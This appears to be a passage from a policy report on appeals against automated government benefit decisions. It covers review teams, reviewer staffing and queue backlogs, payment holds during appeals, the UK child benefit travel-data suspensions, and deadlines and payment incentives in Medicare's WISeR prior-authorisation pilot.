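The explanations AI systems commonly produce rarely meet the overturn standard. A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change in the data that would have changed the result. For example, a letter might tell Ruiz that her benefits would have continued if her income had been below the limit. That would be true, but it would not help her. Freiesleben and colleagues show that such explanations can reveal that a model makes mistakes about people similar to the claimant, but do not show that it made one about her. But Huang and Grote point out that if changing only a person's race would have changed the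 outcome, that can be enough to demand that the decision-maker revoke the decision.

Legal cases also suggest that access to evidence matters a great deal. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, examined 168 disputes over algorithmic decisions in 19 countries. Among those that had ended, challengers succeeded in 101 of the 109 where they had obtained at least some evidence about the system, and in one of the 11 where they had obtained none. Stewart warns that this difference almost certainly reflects which disputes reach a court or regulator, so it does not show that access causes success. Stewart also coded all the cases alone, and counted borderline ones as having partial access if the challengers could make a specific, testable claim about the system. People with a strong case can do that more easily, so "access" partly measures how good the case was.

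### Ruiz's appeal, step by step

Suppose Ruiz's objection reaches a well-equipped team in April. A caseworker opens a review based on her one sentence about the warehouse. He calls her to ask whether she needs help with the process and what else has changed in her life since the agency last checked her claim.

He then gathers evidence that the software did not use. The employer's original record contains the worker's identity number, and it is not Ruiz's. He can tell her that the wages belong to someone else with the same name, but he should not tell her where the other woman works or what she earns.

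That is enough to decide the appeal, but it does not explain how the match happened. Because the source record contradicts the software's result, the caseworker calls the analyst, who reconstructs the decision from the system's logs. These should show which records the software compared, which fields it relied on, and which version was running that night. In this case, the logs show that the software accepted a match on name and year of birth alone. Landau and colleagues consider this kind of reconstruction essential. They hold that a system must be able to produce the same output from the same inputs when someone challenges a decision, which means the agency has to keep old versions of the software.

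If the program is faulty, rerunning it will repeat the mistake. An exact rerun of Jacobs's assessment would have put her in the wrong tier again. The analyst should therefore also use the written rules to work out the result independently, as Fries did in court.

Next, the caseworker decides afresh whether Ruiz was entitled to benefits in the five disputed months, rather than whether the software's conclusion was reasonable given the data it had. She clearly was entitled, and he writes a decision that explains in ordinary language which fact was wrong.

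The agency then has to pay her and cancel the debt. A decision in April leaves one missed month to repay instead of three. The caseworker should check a week later that the money has arrived and the debt is gone, because a reviewer's decision does not always reach the payment system. Stewart treats a successful challenge that produces no correction as a separate type of failure, such as when a bureau admits an error but never updates the record.

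Finally, the analyst searches the March run of 30,000 matches for pairs whose identity numbers differ and finds all 600. If each of those people receives as much as Ruiz, the agency is withholding $492,000 a month. It can now restore payments to the 555 people who never objected without making them apply.

Agencies do not always see this last step as their responsibility. After Arkansas officials learned of the cerebral palsy error, they discussed by email whether people who had not appealed had given up their right to the missing hours. One of them eventually argued for compensation. De Liban responded to the idea of a waiver by saying that nobody could have been expected to appeal over a software fault the department itself had not found.

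### Powers and working conditions

The team in this example could do its work because it had four powers that many reviewers lack.

The review team could open the source records and the vendor's logs. Landau and colleagues say agencies should not let contractors use trade secrecy to block a challenge. In practice, whether an agency can prevent this depends on what the contract says. The team could also reverse the decision, whereas some reviewers can only recommend that another office do so.

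The third power is to pause the system, or at least the faulty rule. If the analyst finds 600 bad matches and the same rule runs again in July, the team will spend the summer correcting errors it already understands. Switching off an entire system is a serious step, so an agency may reasonably reserve it for senior officials. A compromise would let the team suspend a single rule for two weeks, after which the head of the agency must fix the rule or explain in writing why it should resume. Landau and colleagues want every system to have an "off-ramp" of this kind, and acknowledge that officials find it very hard to abandon something they have already spent a great deal on.

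Fourth, the review team must be independent of anyone whose performance is judged by savings. EDPS cites Robodebt, where employees were formally responsible for checking the debt notices, but many processed them without a proper review because internal targets rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy. A review team should not report, for example, to a manager who promised that the matching system would save $10 million.

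Formal powers are of little use to people who have no time to use them or are afraid to. EDPS recommends several organisational measures for staff who oversee automated decisions, and most apply equally well to appeals:

- Reviewers need stable jobs with fair pay and hours, and enough time for the difficulty of the case.
- The organisation must make it clear that nobody will suffer for overriding the system.
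- When something goes wrong, it should investigate the design, the procedures and the workload before blaming the person who approved the output.
- Training should include real examples of the system's failures, since research has found that seeing failures during training can reduce automation bias.

The EDPS also suggests that a second person review critical decisions. This check is easier to organise if the second reviewer sees the first one's conclusion, but two people who judge the case separately are less likely to repeat each other's mistakes. One competent person is enough for Ruiz's wage match. Two independent reviews would make more sense for a decision like the one about Jacobs, who had complex medical needs and could have been seriously harmed by a wrong answer.

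### Lawyers who can analyse data

The US Social Security Administration has combined legal and technical skills in its appeals for longer than most agencies. Its Office of Appellate Operations handles the final appeal within the agency for disability claims, after a hearing before a judge. *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) describes how the office got around a rule that let it hire only lawyers. It looked for lawyers who also had a background in fields such as statistics or computer science, had them decide cases, and borrowed data scientists from elsewhere in the agency to work with them. Eventually about 6 percent of its staff worked on long-term analytics.

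These teams could see patterns that no individual appeal would reveal. They charted why courts and the office itself had sent cases back, and used the charts to find the policies that caused the most errors. Nearly all the errors were inadvertent. Adjudicators had probably developed shortcuts that usually, but not always, gave the right answer. Staff turned the findings into training materials and made hundreds of changes to the procedural guidance. One member of the legal staff proposed a tool called Insight, which flags about 30 kinds of possible problem in a decision, such as an age-related regulation that does not fit the claimant's date of birth.

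The office's output rose from 94 cases per staff member in 2009 to 161 in 2017, but the mixed teams probably didn't cause most of the increase. Before creating them, the office had introduced numerical productivity standards, reorganised the flow of cases and cut the time trainees took to become fully productive from 18 months to five. The staff time this saved made the analytics possible. Internal studies linked Insight to better and faster work, although Glaze and colleagues say formal evaluations of its effect on accuracy have been limited. Appeals across the disability system also remained slow. Between 2008 and 2019, most claimants waited more than a year, and nearly 110,000 people died before receiving a final decision.

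The example shows that an agency can build such a team, even with restrictive hiring rules and no extra budget at the start. It is weaker evidence about automated decisions, because people made most of the errors these teams studied. An analyst reviewing a vendor's software would also need the vendor's logs. The office also struggled to keep these careers attractive, because the usual promotions moved lawyers away from the technical work they had done well.

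### AI that drafts the appeal decision

Insight comments on a decision that a person has prepared. In 2024, Nevada officials approved a contract for Google to build a more ambitious system for unemployment appeals. It would read the transcript of a hearing and draft a ruling for a human referee to check.

This could free referees from hours of writing, and claimants with no income would benefit from faster rulings. But referees would see the machine's answer before forming their own, much like the reviewers who did poorly in experiments. A draft based mainly on the transcript may also give too little weight to a document that nobody discussed aloud. And if software made the original refusal, a claimant could finish an appeal with a person having done little more than approve two machine outputs.

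In a safer version, the referee would record the result and main findings before the software writes them up. An agency that prefers to start with the AI's draft should at least track how often referees change the outcome, and put deliberate errors in some drafts to see whether referees notice.

### The cost of a mixed team

One objection is that no benefits agency can afford to have a caseworker, a lawyer, an analyst and an interpreter examine every disputed payment. People with technical skills are especially hard to recruit, and many of these agencies are small. Money spent on reviewers also cannot be spent on processing new claims.

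But most cases do not need all those people. In a tiered review, one caseworker with access to the source records handles every objection first and passes on only the cases that meet the rules for calling a specialist. At 15 minutes each, the 45 objections to the March matches would take a caseworker about 11 hours. If the analyst then needs two days to trace the matching rule and find the other 555 people, and the lawyer needs half a day to confirm that the agency can reopen their cases, the total is about 31 hours. The lawyers in the Jacobs case spent more than 12 times as long on behalf of one woman. A trial is bound to take longer than an office review, and a medical case would need more than 15 minutes, but the comparison gives some idea of how much work it can take when errors are left for a court to find.

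Smaller agencies could share specialists. For example, a state might employ two analysts for all its benefit programmes. Landau and colleagues recommend central training so that agencies do not each have to develop the expertise. They also want people who hear appeals, including administrative judges, to be trained in the risks of automated systems, which would help a first-tier reviewer recognise when to ask for an analyst.

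Tiering can fail at the first review, because a caseworker who wrongly upholds a decision closes the file and the specialists never see it. A caseworker would have missed the Arkansas errors, since the assessments looked correct and the mistake was in the code. An agency can reduce this risk by having the analyst recalculate a random sample of upheld cases each month, with a larger share from groups that the software may handle badly, such as people with rare conditions. A small sample might have exposed the cerebral palsy error if it had included a few people with the condition.

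## How many reviewers are needed, and what happens to people while they wait?

Even a skilled review team will fail if appeals arrive faster than it can decide them. The number of reviewers an agency needs depends on how many appeals arrive each week, how long each one takes and how many hours a reviewer has for casework. An agency can estimate all three before it switches the software on.

Suppose software decides 10,000 applications a week and refuses 8 percent of them, and a tenth of the people it refuses appeal. That makes 800 refusals and 80 appeals a week. A mix-up like Ana Ruiz's takes minutes to settle and a disputed medical assessment may take a day, so assume an average of three hours. The appeals need 240 hours of work a week. After leave, training and meetings, a full-time reviewer might have 25 hours a week for cases, so the agency needs 240 ÷ 25 = 9.6 reviewers.

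It hires ten, who can decide about 83 appeals a week, only about three more than arrive in a normal week. If 100 appeals arrive one week, 17 are left undecided, and the team needs five normal weeks to catch up. If one reviewer falls ill, the other nine can decide only 75 a week, and the backlog grows by five each week.

### When refusals double

Now suppose the agency adds a new data match, and the software starts refusing 16 percent of cases. If a tenth of those people still appeal, 160 appeals arrive each week. The same ten reviewers decide 83, so the backlog grows by about 77 cases a week.

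| Weeks since refusals doubled | Backlog | Wait for a new appeal |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 307 | 3.7 weeks |
| 8 | 613 | 7.4 weeks |
| 12 | 920 | 11 weeks |
| 26 | 1,993 | 24 weeks |

If reviewers take cases in order, the wait for a new appeal is the backlog divided by *throughput*, the number of cases the team decides per week. After 12 weeks, the backlog is 920 cases and throughput is 83 per week, so a new appeal would wait about 11 weeks. If these were food-assistance cases in the United States, appeals filed from the tenth week on would be decided after the 60-day legal limit.

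Fixing the software still leaves a backlog. If refusals fall back to 800 a week after week 12, the team receives 80 appeals a week and decides 83, so the backlog shrinks by about three a week and takes more than five years to clear. Clearing it in another 12 weeks would take 19 reviewers.

In a stable queue, the average backlog equals the number of arrivals per week multiplied by the average wait in weeks, a result known as Little's law. Outsiders can use it to check an agency's figures. An agency that receives 80 appeals a week and reports a two-week average wait should have about 160 open files. If it has 800, either the reported wait is wrong or the queue is still growing.

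Faster reviews can reduce the need to hire. If reviewers had the source records on screen and the average case took 90 minutes instead of three hours, the original ten could handle all 160 appeals.

### Software adds refusals faster than an agency adds reviewers

To double refusals by hand, an official would have needed more caseworkers. With software, the official can do it in an afternoon, at almost no cost, by lowering a threshold or adding a data match, but the agency still has to recruit and train every additional reviewer. Even after speeding up its training, the US Social Security Administration's appeals office needed five months to make a trainee fully productive. If the agency in the example started training ten new reviewers on the day refusals doubled, the backlog would reach nearly 1,700 before they could work at full speed.

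The cases that reach reviewers may also get harder. Roney Lima do Nascimento's *The human-review queue is the next digital divide* describes ERREKA, an AI system that sorts incoming documents for the provincial government of Gipuzkoa in Spain. It routes documents automatically when its confidence is high, asks an officer for one-click approval when confidence is medium, and leaves the rest to the usual manual process. Do Nascimento considers the design sensible but warns that people with variable incomes, mixed paperwork or an unfamiliar variety of a language may disproportionately end up in the slow queue. These people often already find government hardest to deal with.

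The average wait can fall even when some people wait much longer. Suppose everyone used to wait ten days. After automation, 80 percent get an answer in one day and 20 percent wait 30 days. The average falls to 6.8 days, although a fifth of people now wait three times as long as before. The staffing estimate also rises, because the easy cases that kept the average review time at three hours have left the queue. At four hours each, the original 80 appeals need 12.8 reviewers.

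### A hearing before the money stops

An 11-week wait does much less harm if payments continue in the meantime, which is the purpose of a hold on adverse action. The constitutional basis for such a hold in the United States is the Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), which began with lawsuits by 20 New York City welfare recipients. One of them, Juan DeJesus, had lost his payments for refusing drug counselling, although he said he did not use drugs. The city restored his payments the day after he sued.

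By the time the case reached the court, the city was giving recipients seven days' notice and letting them send a written statement to a senior official. If that official agreed with the cut, payments stopped at once and the recipient could ask for a full hearing afterwards. State rules required the hearing within 10 working days and a decision within 12 more, but it emerged in oral argument that officials did not meet these deadlines.

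The court ruled that the hearing had to take place before the government stopped someone's welfare. Stopping it during a dispute could deprive an eligible person of "the very means by which to live while he waits", and someone searching for food would struggle to fight a bureaucracy. The hearing could be informal, but recipients had to be able to speak to the decision-maker and question witnesses against them. The justices thought most recipients could not make their case effectively in writing, which is also a good reason to doubt an appeal that is only an online form.

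In *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the US Supreme Court did not extend this principle to the disability benefits at issue, which, unlike welfare, do not depend on financial need. But federal regulations now include a hold for the two largest need-based programmes, food assistance (Code of Federal Regulations, 2025) and Medicaid (Code of Federal Regulations, 2026).

| | Food assistance | Medicaid |
|---|---|---|
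| How to keep benefits | Request a hearing within the notice period | Request a hearing before the cut takes effect |
| Disputes only about the law | The state may cut if the hearing official also finds the household's argument invalid | The state may cut if the official finds that only law or policy is at issue |
| If the person loses | The state must claim the money back | The state may recover the cost |

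The deadline for requesting a hold can be too short for the hold to help. For food assistance, the Code of Federal Regulations (2025) requires agencies to send notice at least ten days before cutting benefits. To get California's hold, called "aid paid pending", a household must request a hearing within ten days of the county sending the notice, according to CalFresh Guide's *Continuing benefits while waiting for a fair hearing*. Ruiz's letter took nine days to arrive, so she would have had one day left. However, under the federal rules, a household with a good reason for missing the food-assistance deadline gets its benefits back.

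A hold can also cover a debt. The State of Connecticut's *Fair Hearings Regarding Claims* says that a food-assistance debt is suspended and does not count as delinquent until the hearing decision. The same rule would have kept a collector away from Ruiz.

### What a hold costs

The majority in *Goldberg* accepted that its ruling would cost states money, both for hearings and for benefits paid to ineligible people. States would probably never recover those benefits, because the recipients rarely have the money to repay them. The majority said states could limit the expense by holding hearings promptly and using their staff well. Justice Black, dissenting, objected that the government would have to keep paying people who had deliberately defrauded it.

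A hold, which keeps payments going during review, gives the agency a financial reason to hire enough reviewers. Suppose the 920 people in the queue each receive $820 a month, or about $190 a week. With a hold, the agency pays them about $174,000 a week. If half of them eventually lose, $87,000 of that goes to people who were not entitled to it. Ten extra reviewers, at $2,000 each, would have cost $20,000 a week and prevented the queue. Without a hold, the agency has much less reason to hire them, because each week of delay postpones payments it may owe.

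A hold has drawbacks. Some people who expect to lose may appeal just to keep their benefits longer, which means more appeals to decide. Honest claimants also take a risk, because someone who loses after 11 weeks could owe about $2,100. A slow appeal can therefore hurt even a person whose payments never stopped. Food-assistance households can decline continued benefits to avoid this debt, but the state has to assume they want them unless they say otherwise.

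Exceptions can also be justified. *Goldberg* mentions seizures of spoiled food and mislabelled vitamins, where waiting for a hearing could endanger the public. The exception for legal disputes makes sense when a legislature has cut a benefit for everyone and no hearing could restore it, but it works badly for automated decisions. A claimant who objected that Robodebt's income averaging was unlawful would have been right, and the objection would have been purely legal. Under the Medicaid version, such a person could lose the hold before anyone had ruled on the objection. The food-assistance version is better because the official must first find that the claimant is wrong.

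A government can also apply a hold to a whole programme while it tests the software. New Medicaid work requirements were due to take effect on January 1, 2027, but states may now spend the first six months testing their eligibility systems without cutting off otherwise eligible people for noncompliance (Landi, 2026, *Trump administration delays enforcement of Medicaid work requirements for six months*). The grace period is optional, so people's protection will depend on their state.

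### Child benefit and the missing return journeys

In 2025 the UK tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), stopped child benefit for 23,794 claimants before asking them whether they still lived in the country. HMRC pays the benefit to 6.9 million families, and payments generally end after eight weeks abroad, according to the BBC's *HMRC's suspension of child benefit payments 'cavalier'*. Some families move away without telling HMRC, which might not contact them again until a child turns 16.

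*HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) is an investigation by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, into what went wrong. The Home Office, the interior ministry, matched claimants to airline passenger records and picked out those who appeared to have been away for at least 12 weeks. Both HMRC and the Home Office knew that the records showed only plans to travel, and that some people never boarded.

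In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff checked each match against payroll tax records and removed people who still had a job in the UK. HMRC suspended payments in the remaining 3,656 cases and found 61 percent ineligible. It considered this rate high enough to justify suspending payments before making enquiries.

The experienced staff HMRC had planned to use for the wider rollout in August 2025 were not available in time, so it used temporary staff. HMRC judged the payroll check too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process. The Home Office search also grew from 12 months of travel to five years, and HMRC noticed this only after the rollout had begun.

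The travel data now flagged many people who had never emigrated. The Detail's *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK* describes a family who flew to France for Easter and came home by ferry. Another family had missed their flight because their child had a seizure at the departure gate, according to The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*. People in Northern Ireland who flew out and returned through the Republic of Ireland also appeared never to have come back. Claimants had a month to prove residence, and for trips to most European countries they received a 14-page form with 73 questions.

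HMRC told the auditors that this was not automated decision-making, because staff decided each suspension. But without the payroll check, staff had little evidence besides the travel match at that stage, so the match probably determined most of the suspensions.

The queue grew much as it does in the staffing example. HMRC opened 268 enquiries in the week of September 8 and 5,240 in the week of October 20, when nearly 22,000 were open. Judging by the auditors' weekly figures, only about 320 enquiries closed between the previous week and that one, so new enquiries were arriving about 16 times as fast as old ones closed. Staff could not have closed every enquiry, because many families were still gathering evidence.

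At the end of October, HMRC stopped opening enquiries. It ran a simpler payroll check on the open cases, let people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents, and set up a team to take their calls. About 5,000 enquiries closed in the following week. Temporary staff did learn to run the simpler check, which restored 5,327 payments automatically by mid-November. HMRC might therefore have avoided much of the trouble by simplifying the check from the start.

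By April 2026, HMRC had found 59 percent of the claimants eligible and 38 percent ineligible, and 3 percent of cases were still open. HMRC probably accepted some ineligible people over the phone, so the true eligible share may be a little lower. But even at the pilot's rate, about four in ten suspended families would have been entitled to the money. HMRC had resolved 93 percent of the eligible cases by the end of December, leaving about 1,000 eligible families still waiting.

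HMRC pointed out that it had paid only £3,200 in compensation, to 51 people. That is weak evidence that the harm was small, since claimants had to show financial loss or distress to get anything.

When HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026, it gave people at least a month to reply before stopping any payment. It brought back the early payroll check, added ferry and Channel Tunnel records, excluded people travelling from Northern Ireland to Ireland, and asked for two pieces of evidence instead of four. It also limited new enquiries to 50 a week, and later to 100, so that staff could keep up.

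Asking claimants before suspending their payments would have cost little compared with the £60 million that HMRC estimates the first rollout saved. A family with the average number of children receives about £170 a month at 2026–27 rates, so paying all 9,010 ineligible claimants for one more month would have cost about £1.5 million, some of it recoverable. HMRC's argument for immediate suspension also depended on the pilot's 61 percent rate, which HMRC had achieved using a check it then dropped.

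### What to publish about a queue

Do Nascimento proposes that every public AI service that refers cases to people should have a dashboard for its human queue from the first day. The most useful measures for someone waiting are:

- **Time to first meaningful human action.** An automatic acknowledgement does not count. Someone has to have opened the file and done something with it.
- **The 90th percentile.** Nine in ten cases take no longer than this. If 85 of 100 cases take five days and 15 take 90 days, the median is five days but the 90th percentile is 90.
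- **The age of the oldest open case.** Statistics based on closed cases leave out anyone who is still waiting.
- **Abandonment.** If a fifth of the 920 people in the example give up, the expected wait falls from 11 weeks to about nine, and the agency appears to have improved.

He would also show how many cases each reviewer has, how often reviewers change the outcome, and whether a benefit stops or a deadline keeps running while people wait. The child benefit case suggests adding the time until the money arrives, because a family can win weeks before getting paid.

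Governments already collect some of this information. Do Nascimento mentions Singapore's ServiceSG, which combines queue management with a statistical dashboard, and New Zealand's police, who had 5,000 non-emergency reports waiting. The police reduced that backlog by managing cases centrally and routing them automatically. They got replies out in four hours, when some people had previously waited two weeks. Neither example involves appeals against automated decisions, and an internal dashboard doesn't make the figures public.

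In the UK, auditors published figures months later showing how many child benefit enquiries HMRC had opened each week and how many remained open. HMRC could not tell the auditors how long families had waited on average for their payments to resume. Its totals were also unreliable. Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* reported that HMRC said it had resumed payments in 17,048 cases by the end of December. In March, HMRC put the number of eligible claimants at 13,700 and said it had found recording errors in its earlier figures, according to a summary of the Treasury Committee's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026).

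Measuring the queue is most useful if the agency has to act on the result. Do Nascimento recommends testing the queue for 30 days on past or shadow cases before launch, then setting a maximum age for cases and a trigger for adding staff, changing the threshold or pausing the automation. If the agency in the staffing example set a maximum wait of three weeks, its trigger would be a backlog of 250 cases. The backlog would reach that size in the fourth week after refusals doubled. The agency could still clear it in a month at that point by pausing the new match and borrowing seven or eight reviewers.

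## What makes a deadline in a vendor contract binding?

Even a review team with enough people may have to wait for the vendor. Ana Ruiz's reviewer needs the employer's wage record and the system's logs, and someone has to change the matching rule before it pairs the same two women again. If the vendor controls the records and the code, it also controls how long both tasks take. The legal deadlines for appeals apply to the agency, so the agency has to bind the vendor by writing a service level into the contract.

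### Five parts of an enforceable deadline

Ruiz's agency could write "the vendor shall respond to appeals within three days" and still wait a month for a useful response. The vendor could start counting the days only when it considers a request complete, send an acknowledgement on day three and report perfect compliance. To prevent this, the contract has to specify five things.

| Part | Weak wording | Stronger wording |
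|---|---|---|
| When the clock starts and stops | From receipt of a complete request | From the first request by any route, with one pause while the claimant finds a document the vendor has named |
| What counts as resolved | The vendor has replied | The reviewer has the record, or the correction has reached the payment system |
| Who measures | The vendor, in a monthly report | The agency, from time stamps it can read itself |
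| What a breach costs | "Appropriate remedies" | A fixed deduction per case per day |
| What happens to the claimant | Nothing | Payments resume until the vendor answers |

The last row matters most to Ruiz, because a deduction compensates the agency and leaves her rent unpaid.

US courts generally enforce an agreed sum for a breach, known as *liquidated damages*, only if it is a reasonable estimate of the loss. Ruiz loses $820 a month, or about $27 a day, so a deduction of $25 a day would be easy to defend. Some agencies already use liquidated damages in ordinary contracts. Virginia DMAS (2025), the state's Medicaid agency, reported that its compliance committee issued seven notices to health plans at one meeting, over matters such as claims processing and transport. The notices included three awards of liquidated damages and four corrective action plans.

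### Medicare's three-day limit

Medicare is the US public health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people. Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, has rarely required *prior authorisation*, meaning approval before treatment. On January 1, 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) began Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR), a six-year pilot that expands prior authorisation in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. In each state, one company uses AI and clinicians to review requests for 13 services, including steroid injections for back pain and implanted nerve stimulators.

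CMS had reasons to try this. Its *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) cites an estimate that traditional Medicare spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion on low-value services in 2022. It also cites an evaluation of an earlier authorisation scheme, for repeated ambulance journeys, that found no adverse effect on quality of care or access to it.

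Under CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), the company should typically decide within three days of receiving a request. It has two days if a longer wait could endanger the patient's life, health or ability to recover. A doctor may also skip the request, treat the patient and bill Medicare, in which case the company reviews the bill before Medicare pays.

Software may not refuse a request by itself. A clinician must review every refusal, though that clinician may be subject to automation bias. The doctor can resubmit a refused request as often as she likes, and when she does, she can ask to discuss it with a clinician who has expertise in the patient's condition. The company must decide during that conversation or, if something prevents it, within the next 24 hours.

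These second reviews are useful, but the company is reviewing its own refusal. To reach Medicare's independent appeal system, the doctor has to provide the treatment anyway, submit the bill and wait for Medicare to deny it. If the hospital won't risk an unpaid bill, the patient never reaches an independent appeal.

### When the three days start and what ends them

The deadline runs from when the company receives the request, which can be some time after the doctor sends it. Doctors may send requests through the regional contractors that process Medicare claims, but CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* warns that this route can take longer than 72 hours because the contractor has to forward the request and return the answer. CMS told doctors to use this route while a company's online portal was not working. A company with a broken portal could therefore make patients wait longer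 without missing its deadline.

The guide closes one similar gap. Each request needs a tracking number, which a regional contractor may take 24 to 36 hours to create, but the company must decide on the request within three days even if it doesn't have the number yet.

The company can dismiss a request without deciding whether the patient needs the treatment. If the patient's Medicare number is missing or invalid, the company can dismiss the request, and the doctor must start again. It can also dismiss duplicates, so a doctor who hears nothing and resends a request may have the second one dismissed. Both rules are reasonable ways to manage a queue, but a contract that counted dismissals as on-time decisions would reward the company for finding small defects. When a doctor bills without requesting approval first, she has 45 days to supply medical records, and the company's three days begin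 only after it has received everything it needs.

Doctors may still not be paid after a request is approved. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* describes doctors in Arizona who obtained authorisation but were then refused payment because of a billing mismatch. For the doctor, the matter is resolved when Medicare pays, so a service level should cover every step the vendor controls up to payment.

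The guide does not provide for automatic approval if the three days pass without an answer. The patient can keep waiting, or the doctor can go ahead without knowing whether Medicare will pay.

### What a late answer costs the company

CMS pays the companies for refusals. Approvals earn nothing. The payment for each qualifying refusal is:

**payment = benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier**

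The *benchmark* is roughly what Medicare usually spends when a patient in that area receives the service, excluding the patient's share. The *discount* is the share of claims for the service that Medicare's contractors in that state denied as medically unnecessary in 2025. CMS subtracts it so companies do not get credit for savings Medicare would have made anyway. The *quality multiplier* depends on the company's score on quality measures, which include timeliness and accuracy.

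If a service has a benchmark of $4,000 and a discount of 10 percent, the discount leaves $3,600, and a quarter of that is $900.

| Quality score | Multiplier | Payment per refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 85 to 100 | 100% | $900 |
| 60 to 84 | 95% | $855 |
| Below 60 | 90% | $810 |

Poor timeliness and accuracy together therefore cost the company at most $90 per refusal. A company whose score falls from 59 to 10 loses no more money.

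Hiring enough people to answer on time could easily cost more than the penalty for missing the deadline. Suppose a company issues 1,000 paid refusals in a quarter, so the worst score costs it $90,000. If it needs four more reviewers to meet the deadline, and each costs $2,000 a week, or $26,000 a quarter, they would cost $104,000. The company would save $14,000 by missing the deadline, and clinicians would probably cost more than $2,000 a week.

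The penalty also arrives late. CMS settles each quarter's accounts at least 120 days after the quarter ends, so a missed deadline in January doesn't reduce any payment before the end of July. CMS may advance half of the projected payment, calculated without the quality adjustment.

A successful challenge costs the company far more. If the company approves a resubmission sent within 120 days, or the doctor wins a later appeal, CMS withholds the whole $900 or takes it back. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* argues that this rule discourages wrongful refusals. It adds that CMS audits decisions and pays a company only once per patient and service, while the company bears the cost of every resubmission.

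That is a fair point about refusals that doctors contest, but at worst, a wrongful refusal usually earns the company nothing. If four in five wrongly refused patients get the decision reversed, and each reversal costs the company $100 in staff time, then the company gains $900 from the patient who gave up and spends $400 on the other four, for a net gain of $500. Only the audits and the heavier sanctions can make such refusals unprofitable.

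Those sanctions are corrective action plans, withheld payments and removal from the pilot. The threat of removal is partly credible because 66 companies applied for the six places, according to EFF, a digital-rights group that sued CMS for records. But replacing a company takes time, and patients would still need decisions in the meantime.

### The first months of WISeR

About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, the Ohio company, told CMS that its software would lack some functions and that it had not had time to test it fully with doctors. It planned to approve every request until the software was ready. Since CMS would not delay the start, Innovaccer wrote, "auto-affirming is the only path available."

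Cohen (2026), in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, describes this exchange and other material from about 1,000 pages that CMS released because of the lawsuit. Approving everything was probably the kindest fallback for patients, although it suspended the checks that CMS had hired the company to make. It may not have worked smoothly even for patients, and an approval is little help to someone waiting for surgery if it can't get through the system. In March, a medical provider complained that some Ohio cases had waited more than six weeks for a tracking number.

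CMS wrote to four of the six companies between January and March. Hanson (2026), in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts*, describes the letters and the replies:

- **New Jersey.** On February 6, CMS told Genzeon that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some after 23 days. Genzeon took "full responsibility" and said it had resolved most of the causes.
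- **Arizona.** On February 27, CMS told Zyter it had learned that the company had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients. Zyter replied that it had joined the pilot about a month after the others, that the problems were technical and had not affected clinical review, and that it was meeting the deadlines as of February 28.
- **Ohio.** Innovaccer's portal was due to open on January 5. CMS gave it until February 5, found on February 20 that it had missed that date too, and threatened to withhold payment if it did not submit a corrective plan on time.
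- **Washington.** On March 17, CMS asked Virtix Health about blank or incomplete decision letters and a pattern of refusals that raised questions about whether it was following the programme's guidance.

The records released to EFF contain no written reply from Innovaccer or Virtix. CMS later required a corrective plan from Virtix for missing the 72-hour limit, according to Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026). The finding concerned the company's operations, not the accuracy of its AI.

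EFF found in an internal status report that one request went unanswered for 83 days. That delay might not have changed the company's pay under WISeR's formula, because a single case barely affects a quarterly score. A deduction of $25 for each late day would have cost the company $2,000, more than twice what it could earn by refusing a $4,000 treatment.

Many of these failures happened because portals did not open, letters did not go out, or information did not pass properly between companies and contractors. The speed of the AI had little to do with them. A vendor might demonstrate software that analyses a file in seconds and still leave the patient waiting three weeks for the result, which is a good reason to define "resolved" by what reaches the doctor.

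### Waits in Washington hospitals

The most detailed public figures on patients' waits come from a Washington State Hospital Association survey of 16 hospitals. *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, from Senator Maria Cantwell's office, reports that procedures that used to take about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks. At the University of Washington's medical system, answers took 15 to 20 days on average, and almost 100 patients were waiting for steroid injections. Hospitals also complained that only the employee who submitted a request could see its progress in Virtix's portal, so a case could be delayed while that employee was on holiday.

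Michael Edgerly, a 78-year-old retired mailman with severe back pain, saw his neurosurgeon in February and received a refusal on March 4. Virtix approved the injection on March 30, more than seven weeks after the first application. By then he had cancelled an anniversary cruise because he could not leave the house. After the injection, he could walk again.

The survey is weaker evidence than its headline suggests. Cantwell opposes the programme, and hospitals have an interest in fewer checks on their bills. Her office does not explain how the association chose the 16 hospitals or how the hospitals measured their waits. The report describes the two-to-eight-week comparison as the time until approval in one place and the time until the procedure is complete in another. It also gives the urgent limit as one day, although CMS's limit is two, and lists "pre-WISeR approval times" of one and three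 days for treatments that mostly needed no approval before WISeR. Those times look more like official limits than measurements. Still, CMS's own letters and status reports confirm long delays in several states, so the main uncertainty is how typical the survey's figures are.

CMS could settle much of this by publishing the decision times, which the companies have to report. CMS can also audit the companies' decisions. But in June 2026, the Office of Representative DelBene (2026) released a letter in which members of Congress complained that CMS had published no comprehensive data and asked for answers by July 15. The public learned of the 459 New Jersey cases only through a lawsuit, eight months after CMS had raised them with the company.

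### WISeR in Congress

Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. told Cantwell that excessive delays were unacceptable and that he would work with her office to fix them, according to RISE Health's *Another report finds WISeR pilot causing longer delays, higher costs*. In May, the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, concluded that CMS should have submitted the notice launching WISeR to Congress before it took effect. Senator Ron Wyden had the opinion printed in the Congressional Record (2026) and proposed a resolution to overturn the programme.

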